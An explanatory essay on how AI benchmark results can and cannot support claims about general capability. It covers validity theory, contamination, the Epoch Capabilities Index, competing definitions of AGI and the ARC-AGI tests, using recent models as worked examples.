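# How AI capability evaluations can support claims about general progress

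## What benchmarks are and why general claims drawn from them are disputed

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be school mathematics problems, photographs to label or faulty computer code to repair. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, most often large language models (LLMs). LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject.

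Many people take rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI in general is becoming more capable, an inference that has long been disputed. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that companies test their models on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding", and that regulators and investors already act on such claims.

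### One question from one benchmark

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four. The picture, question and answer together make up one item.

The researchers, who work at Google, gave every model each item six times. A separate AI model compared each response with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. The simplest score is the share of responses marked right, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. The items come in groups of four close variants, and a much stricter score gives a model credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra got credit for 92.4%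 of the groups.

A score also depends on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software and amount of computation a model is given. Here the models received each question without further instructions and could not search the web or run code. They ran at a chosen "effort" level, which controls how much they reason before answering. This setting alone can change a score substantially. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strict measure at high effort and 63.1% on the same questions at low effort.

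A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. Kelly and colleagues ranked 18 models by the strict measure, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon one place above OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Ranking by single tries would put GPT-6.1 Sol ahead, 96.1% to 95.6%. Both gaps are well inside the margin of error, so neither order is good evidence of which model is better.

Someone could draw three conclusions of increasing breadth from a model's success with the mugs. The narrowest is about performance, that the model answered this item correctly in this setup. A broader one is about capability, or what the model can do across a range of tasks, in this case counting objects in pictures. The broadest is about general capability, which covers many kinds of tasks, including ones that aren't in the test. People who speak of a model's "visual understanding" or "intelligence" usually mean something like this.

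Even inferring a model's capability from its performance can be wrong. Kelly and colleagues describe a group of four spatial questions that they had checked by hand to make sure the logic was the same. Fifteen of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants received 11 wrong answers in total. An evaluator who used only those three would have credited most of the models with a skill they did not reliably have.

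### Words borrowed from the testing of people

Psychologists and educational researchers faced these problems long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A construct is a property, such as reasoning, that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Stanford HAI uses the term criterion for a quantity that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic.

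Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less confident that it measures "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model could raise its score by improving at either.

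Reliability is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated. A model that gets the mug question right on four tries out of six gives an unreliable result on that item, and a tester who asked only once would learn little. A model that answers "five" every time is perfectly reliable, even though it is always wrong. Kelly and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean being right every time. They found that, on average, roughly half of the models' shortfall on this strict measure came from items the models always missed and half from items they sometimes missed.

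Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. GSM8K is probably contaminated, since Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. To reduce the risk, *Humanity's First Exam* published 112 of its items and kept the other 432 private.

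A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Whether this happens depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. If a model needs only one right answer in sixteen tries at a group, 14 of the 18 models on the *Humanity's First Exam* leaderboard score 100%. If all sixteen answers must be right, the same 14 models score between 44.7% and 92.4%.

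### The argument of 2021

The best-known case against general claims is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a 1974 *Sesame Street* picture book in which the Muppet monster Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms, which include a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room for things you find on a wall, follow no system. When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

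Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of "general" ability resemble this museum. They concentrate on two that were dominant at the time, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of language tasks. They ask whether a dataset can measure even one broad ability, such as vision or language, and leave aside the question of human-level artificial intelligence.

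The argument starts from the observation that a benchmark is a particular set of tasks that somebody chose, often for convenience. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The eight or nine tasks that remained reflect what language researchers found interesting at the time rather than the full range of skills that understanding a language requires. They largely leave out negation and the ways in which people mean more than they literally say.

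A benchmark is also finite. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as its predecessors, but the list was still fixed. Its creators acknowledged that the dataset was already close to the limit of what people could label by hand.

A benchmark is also a product of the place, time and language in which it was made. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and just over 2% from China and India together. If its creators had searched for pictures in Hindi, the results for "wedding", and even for "spice", would have looked very different.

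General ability, as people usually mean it, has none of these limits. Someone who knows a language can use it for any task that involves that language, including tasks no test-maker has thought of. Raji and colleagues therefore conclude that a high score on a list of tasks cannot by itself show progress towards general ability, and they do not expect a longer list to help.

The paper accepts that benchmarks have been useful for concrete jobs such as speech recognition, where one can ask whether the test resembles the work. It also accepts that a good result on GLUE can show that a model generalizes across GLUE's own tasks. Its model for good practice is land surveying, the trade that gave us the word "benchmark". Surveyors take measurements to learn the shape of the terrain, not to find out who has walked furthest along one path. For broader questions, the paper recommends other methods in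 addition to benchmarks, including tests that deliberately cover each type of case and close study of a system's errors.

The objection that benchmarks are finite is weak on its own, because it would rule out nearly all empirical knowledge. Every sample is finite, yet a poll of a thousand voters can still tell us something about millions. The objection about selection is much stronger. A poll works because the pollster has a defensible way of choosing whom to ask, and GLUE's creators had no comparable way of choosing tasks from the whole of language use. Raji and colleagues seem to recognize this when they write that a legitimate test of general ability would draw its tasks from a system or a theory of the ability. This implies that such a test is possible in principle, which they try to rule out elsewhere in the paper.

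Later evidence supports the complaint about selection. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 12.3% of cases the creators had taken their items only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% had done so in part. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators claimed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the systematic lack of validity, or of evidence for it, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading". Missing evidence alone does not justify that conclusion, because an unvalidated benchmark may still measure something real, although readers have no good way of knowing whether it does.

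### What tests of people suggest

People who are more optimistic about general claims can point to tests of humans. A game theory exam has perhaps a dozen questions, and teachers still conclude from the answers that a student understands the subject. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that psychologists test reasoning with small tasks such as syllogisms, analogies and number series. These tests are also specific, finite and the product of one culture. But psychologists have spent decades checking how the results relate to one another, to other abilities such as working memory, and to what people achieve elsewhere, and this evidence suggests that the tests do measure something worth calling reasoning.

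Why do a few questions go so far with people? Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept in theory, but people fall into only a few of them. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, and one well-chosen question will expose the mistake. Let F_h stand for all the ways in which people interpret a concept, right or wrong. The authors call a minimal set of questions a "keystone" if the only interpretation in F_h that gets all of them right is the correct one. Exam-writers look for keystones. The same questions will work for language models if F_l, the set of ways in which models interpret the concept, is the same as F_h. (Strictly, it is enough that models make no mistakes that people never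 make.)

The researchers tested whether models meet that condition, using seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example. A person who can define a slant rhyme can normally write one. The models tested, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, are long out of date, so their failure rates are no guide to current systems.

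The condition still matters, though, and newer evidence indicates that models and people make mistakes on different kinds of questions. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 types of question and found that models tended to do better on the types that people found harder (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model got wrong, so the sample doesn't represent everything models do. It still shows that a human score and a model's score on the same test need not mean the same thing.

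Some researchers would therefore stop giving human tests to AI. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the makers of a psychological test calibrate it on a particular human population, and nobody has shown that it works the same way outside that population. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises the more practical objection that developers can look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out the solution themselves and write it into the program, so that the score reflects the developers' intelligence.

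Neither objection applies to the methods psychologists use to validate their tests, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends using those methods to build new tests of broad ability for AI. AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists. They can easily give the same language model another benchmark, as Freiesleben observes, whereas it is hard to keep the same volunteers in a laboratory for hundreds of tests.

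The comparison with people therefore answers the strongest version of the 2021 argument, but it does not show that the claims under attack were correct. A limited set of tasks can support a wider conclusion when there is further evidence for it, and adding subjects to the test does not always provide that evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles is equally consistent with the hypothesis that a model has general capability and the hypothesis that it does well on short, self-contained problems resembling its training data. Telling the two apart requires changing the conditions suspected of explaining the success, or testing the model on the kind of case the claim is about.

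The dispute concerns three things. The first is whether performance on listed tasks shows ability on unlisted ones. The second is how tests affect research, because scientists work towards the targets they are given. Raji and colleagues recall that in the 1960s the pursuit of chess led the field to focus on methods for searching ahead through possible moves, at the expense of other problems and approaches. The third is the credibility of those who run the tests. Google's researchers wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, ranked Google's models against those of its competitors, and used a Google model to mark the answers. They also had a competitor's model review the answers marked wrong, and it classed about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

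## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a model that scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI computes this index from results on many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the index as a single "general capability" scale and report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. A reader might conclude from the new record that AI has become more generally capable.

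The claim may be right, but nobody can test it as it stands, because it doesn't specify which earlier model Fable 5.2 has to beat, on what kinds of work, or whether "AI" means the best model on sale or the whole field. If a new model proved more theorems than its predecessor but wrote worse software, one person could count this as evidence for the claim and another as evidence against it.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

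GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A good result on it could lead someone to any of these claims:

1. The model answered 80% of the GPQA questions correctly.
2. The model can answer graduate-level science questions.
3. The model can reason scientifically.
4. The model is more generally capable than its predecessor.
5. AI in general is progressing.

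Concluding from the 80% score that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general moves from a claim about performance to one about capability, which here includes questions that aren't multiple choice. "Scientific reasoning" is a construct, so a claim about it also requires evidence that rules out other explanations for the score, such as recall of textbook material. Calling the model more generally capable requires results from outside science and a second model for comparison. A claim about progress in AI as a whole requires results from a series of models from different developers, using a measure that keeps its meaning from year to year.

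Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use GPQA in a similar way in *Measurement to Meaning*. They argue that the evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond what the testers measured. They recommend first deciding whether the claim is about a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion, which testers can measure directly. "Models with higher GPQA scores do better on PhD qualifying exams" is a claim about a criterion. A researcher could check it by giving several models both tests, without having to define reasoning.

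Companies often make claims about named abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in "areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". A more specific claim about reasoning, which tests could show to be false, might be that Fable 5.2 solves more newly written deduction and planning problems than Fable 5.1 does with the same tools and computing budget, and that it still does better on problems that need no specialist knowledge.

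### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a score good evidence of a construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations linking it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning ability, for example, should show up in performance on syllogisms and number series, correlate with working memory, and correlate little with emotional intelligence. Testers who follow this account need to write down the expected relations and check whether the scores fit them.

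Samuel Messick's unified account of validity, from 1989, treats evidence about a test's content, its correlations and the consequences of using it as parts of a single judgement about whether people are justified in reading and using the scores as they do. If a company replaced its scientists with a model because of a GPQA score, the results of that decision would bear on whether that use of the score was valid.

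Michael Kane divided this broad judgement into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, a firm that wants a model to repair its software might look at a coding benchmark. The scoring inference goes from the model's answers to its score, and fails if the benchmark marks faulty repairs as correct. Generalisation goes from that score to the score the model would get on other items of the same kind. Extrapolation extends the conclusion to work outside the test, here the firm's own code. The last inference, about using the model, depends on how much mistakes would harm the firm.

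In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its liquid expand. A reasoning benchmark would meet it only if models had something inside them that amounted to reasoning, and if having more of it caused models to score higher.

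### The case for starting with a network

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best one for current research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Weakening Borsboom's account so that a capability is just the behaviour itself would leave little of its causal idea, because success on one task doesn't cause success on another.

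Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to check an inference about reasoning but give little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network as their foundation.

Freiesleben describes how researchers could build a reasoning benchmark in four steps. They would start with a network of abilities, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and one general factor at the top. They would then write a separate benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. Next they would combine the task scores into a weighted average and check whether it correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence.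 If the results conflicted with the theory, they would have to revise the tests or the network.

One of Borsboom's two objections to this approach is that few psychological terms have a place in a network distinctive enough to pick out a single thing. Freiesleben reasonably answers that psychologists' networks may be thin because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily test a language model on more benchmarks.

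Borsboom's other reply is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and adding more benchmarks does not answer this objection. Scores on reasoning and memory tests could rise and fall together, as the network predicts, only because some developers train their models for both and others for neither. Such a pattern fits more than one explanation, as Reynolds pointed out about success across subjects. Freiesleben concedes that a good fit between theory and data does not meet Borsboom's standard, and claims only that it partly justifies using words like "reasoning".

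Resolving conflicts also carries a risk. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because the methods for building them are immature. But the network comes from a theory of human beings. Some studies suggest that language models combine very strong reasoning with very weak working memory. This could be a fault in the tests or a real difference between models and people, and researchers who kept blaming the tests would never discover such a difference. Freiesleben allows for revising the network but offers no rule for when to do so.

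The objection to Messick and Kane matters less when a claim is about a criterion. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms can compare the model's benchmark scores with its results on tax forms without having to define reasoning. A nomological network also doesn't help determine whether a benchmark's answers were marked correctly.

The accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Cronbach and Meehl themselves wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted by Salaudeen and colleagues). For a claim about general capability, it makes sense to lay out the argument with Kane's chain and use a network to explain what "general capability" means. Borsboom's question about causes then applies to any correlations found. Freiesleben's main point still holds, because nobody can check whether a test measures general capability without first deciding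 what the term covers.

### Why broader claims need more evidence

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general problem in a short formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Benchmark results for a set of models imply a conclusion only together with additional assumptions, and those assumptions change with the conclusion. To infer how well a model would do on new questions of the same kind, it is enough to have many questions that are sampled independently from one population and are independent of the model. To infer how it would do on other benchmarks, researchers also need evidence that performance holds up when the data and the scoring rule change. A conclusion about a whole task, such as classifying images, further requires that the benchmark capture what matters about the task. A conclusion about a construct such as reasoning also requires a theory of the construct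 and questions that represent what the theory connects with it.

A broad conclusion depends on narrower ones, so it needs their conditions to hold as well as its own. If a claim rests on five independent conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison with a bridge, where one failed span can make crossing impossible, and recommend looking for the weakest span first. Their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a failed condition leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false.

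Evidence that doesn't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether falling error rates on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, showed that computers were getting better at classifying images in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Other image collections gave similar results. ImageNet results are therefore a fairly good guide to how models rank on other image collections, but a poor guide to their error rates. Researchers can still use the rankings to claim that newer models are better, but they can say much less about how much better.

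Low scores should be interpreted with the same care. In 2017 sociologists held a contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 entries reached only 0.23 even on the most predictable outcome. This doesn't show that lives are unpredictable, because the contest had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up influences that the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor. Anyone who infers from a failed benchmark that AI cannot do something faces a similar problem.

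Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence into five types of validity. They apply these to GPQA, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it.

| Type of validity | Question | GPQA as a test of scientific reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the relevant material? | Experts wrote the questions, but some subfields may be missing |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an established measure, or predict a later result? | Human experts provide a standard, but there is no evidence that scores predict later performance |
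| Construct | Do scores behave as the construct should? | Reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge and memorisation |
| External | Do results hold in other settings and formats? | There is no comparison with other science tests |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Employers might replace people with unsuitable technology |

A claim about answering multiple-choice science questions depends mainly on content and external validity. A claim about some other measurable result, such as exam marks, depends mainly on criterion validity. A claim about reasoning needs all five kinds of validity.

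### What benchmark creators report

The audit by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often this evidence exists. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers answered questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its creators chose the items and scored the answers, and what they concluded.

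Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the articles, but that figure may give too favourable an impression because they counted quite modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, which is the first step in checking Cronbach and Meehl's expected relations. Only 16.0% compared models using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers judge whether a small gap between two models is more than chance.

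Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define what they want to measure and measure only that, for example by not deducting marks for reasoning when a model gets the answer format wrong. They should choose items that represent the whole task. Problems from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it performs with larger numbers. Creators who reuse old datasets should acknowledge the drawbacks, and all creators should prepare for contamination by keeping some items private. They should also compare models with proper statistics, study the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

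The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The audit left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review and everything published after 2024, so its figures do not apply directly to the benchmarks behind a 2026 index.

### The argument for the ECI record

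A testable version of the claim might be that Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6 Astra on most kinds of intellectual work people do on computers, including kinds that no ECI benchmark covers, and that this is part of a wider advance in AI. "Most kinds" is still vague, so someone would have to list the kinds of work before running the test. A score of 174 supports the claim only if every link in the table below holds.

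| Link | What has to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The benchmark results are correct and the test setups comparable | Fable 5.2 loses its lead when testers re-mark the answers or give both models the same tools and computing budget |
| Generalisation | Fable 5.2 would do as well on new questions of the same kinds | The lead disappears on newly written, private questions |
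| Combination | The index turns the results into a stable order | Astra comes out ahead after a reasonable change in the benchmarks or the calculation |
| Shared ability | The benchmarks have an ability in common that deserves the name "general capability" | Skills in different fields vary independently, or scores rise together only because developers train for all the tests |
| Extrapolation | Models with higher ECI scores do better at work outside the benchmarks | Fable 5.2 does no better at such work than models with lower scores |
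| From one model to AI | The record belongs to a broader trend | Other developers' models stop improving |

Kane's inference about use is unnecessary here because the claim is not about what anyone should do. It would be needed if, for example, a government decided to regulate every model with an ECI above 170.

The scoring link needs care because models can enter the index with different sets of results. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks, then estimates capability with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. This method allows models to be compared despite their different sets of results, but it cannot correct benchmark scores that were wrong.

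Evidence on generalisation comes from a different index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated model quality from benchmark scores to track the quality-adjusted price of AI services. Removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but moved the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points. That shift is large compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points. If contamination affects the ECI in the same way, it is a bigger threat to the claim that Fable 5.2 is five points ahead than to the claim that it is ahead.

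The five-point lead also needs caution because published scores for Astra differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166 when it held the record, three points below the figure in *The Epoch Brief*. Three points is a lot compared with a lead of five, although a revision that raised every model equally would not change the order. Epoch had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved those of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies the treatment of perfect scores as one choice that affects the new version.

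Epoch AI set the size of a point by convention, assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, so a claim that it is more capable than GPT-5 would be much safer than the claim about Astra.

In Lee's figures, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. This is consistent with the idea of a shared ability, since a person can be very able in general and still be worse than a colleague at one subject. But it shows that a model can be more generally capable than another without being better at everything. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, yet a software company might reasonably have preferred Fable 5.1.

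Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. This would refute a claim that Fable 5.2 can replace Epoch's staff. It does not refute the claim here, which is only that Fable 5.2 does better than Astra, because a model can improve a great deal and still fall below a fixed standard. Finding that higher-scoring models did no better on these tasks than lower-scoring ones would count against the claim.

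A single record is weak evidence about AI in general. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but call its score "just one data point". The trend is better evidence. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. For models that don't reason this way, the rate is 6 points a year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all held the record during that time, so the rise does not depend on one company. However, the trend describes only the best models, and the cheaper ones that many people use could be improving faster or more slowly.

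## Deciding what "general" means and choosing tasks to match

The tasks that belong in a test of the claim about Claude Fable 5.2 depend on what "general" means. A general AI might be one that has the full range of human mental abilities, one that learns new skills quickly, or one that can do most of the work people do for pay. These meanings require different tests, and a model can look impressive on one while doing badly on another.

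### The range of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper takes its list of skills from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also suggested as a basis for a reasoning benchmark. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well.

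The definition has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Most domains are divided into smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, gives 2% each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One question on common sense is whether it takes longer to make a sandwich than to bake bread. The definition describes the tasks but has no fixed dataset, and anyone can test a model on them by hand or with the best benchmarks available at the time.

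GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The domain scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 in reasoning, where GPT-4 scored 0. But neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 for retrieving memories or for speed.

The best argument for this approach is that psychologists settled the list before anyone was promoting a language model, so they couldn't have chosen it to favor one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for this, because nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a model fail at it. The approach also partly meets Raji and colleagues' demand that a test of general ability draw its tasks from a theory of that ability.

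However, it is a theory of how people differ from one another. An ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree barely shows up in that kind of data, because it doesn't separate high scorers from low ones, but a machine could still lack it. Counting a few objects in a picture may be an example, since many models have trouble with it and people rarely do. A list that covers the main differences between people could therefore miss some of the main ways machines differ from them.

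The theory also leaves the choice of domains partly open. One version of it has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. A model with no such ability could score at most 0.5 out of 1, however well it reasoned.

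Another objection, from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), is that averaging the domain scores lets great strength in one domain hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions could count as generally intelligent, yet such a system could score 90%. This is a problem for anyone who uses the score to track progress, though not for the definition of AGI itself, which requires 100%. Multiplying the domain scores instead would be too harsh, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on memory storage, so both totals would be zero and would hide every improvement between them. Publishing all ten scores is safer.

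Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. The score also gives little evidence of how a model would handle a task unlike any on the list.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that lists of skills measure the wrong thing. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know about in advance. Suppose one program plays chess well after a thousand practice games and another plays equally well after a hundred million. A chess tournament would rank them as equals, but the first is more likely to adapt if the rules change.

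Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out several terms, the formula amounts to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the test differ greatly from those the system has encountered. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method exists for finding those lengths, so the formula is useful for designing tests but not for scoring models.

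Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting and the notion of an object, which keeps differences in prior knowledge small. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles private to prevent contamination. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

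ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures intelligence by "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. The organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human standard at the median number of moves among those who finished each level.

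Scores on both tests have risen very quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize Foundation results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The foundation also runs a competition in which programs must work offline, under much tighter computing limits than commercial models face. The winning score there rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The competition also uses different puzzles, so the two sets of scores should not be joined into a single curve. But the competition results show that the improvement does not depend on one company's most expensive model.

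Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted setup and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games, and they acknowledge that they were wrong.

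GPT-6 Astra passed these tests, which is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat solutions they have already seen. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. In this type of game, it learned from fewer moves than most people need.

The result is less conclusive about intelligence as Chollet defined it, because action efficiency covers only what happens after a game begins. Training a model beforehand on thousands of similar home-made games could raise its score without any penalty, whereas Chollet's formula includes prior knowledge in the denominator. Keeping the test games private prevents memorisation but not this kind of practice.

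The competition entries also show how much scores depend on engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. Some versions were trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, though none trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than any one component. Part of the achievement therefore belongs to the people who built the system. Chollet made the same complaint about giving human intelligence tests to machines.

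Accuracy alone can also hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many failures on open-ended tasks. Both are right that the format is narrow. A defensible conclusion is that the best models now learn small, self-contained puzzles about as efficiently as ordinary people do, and that other kinds of learning need separate tests.

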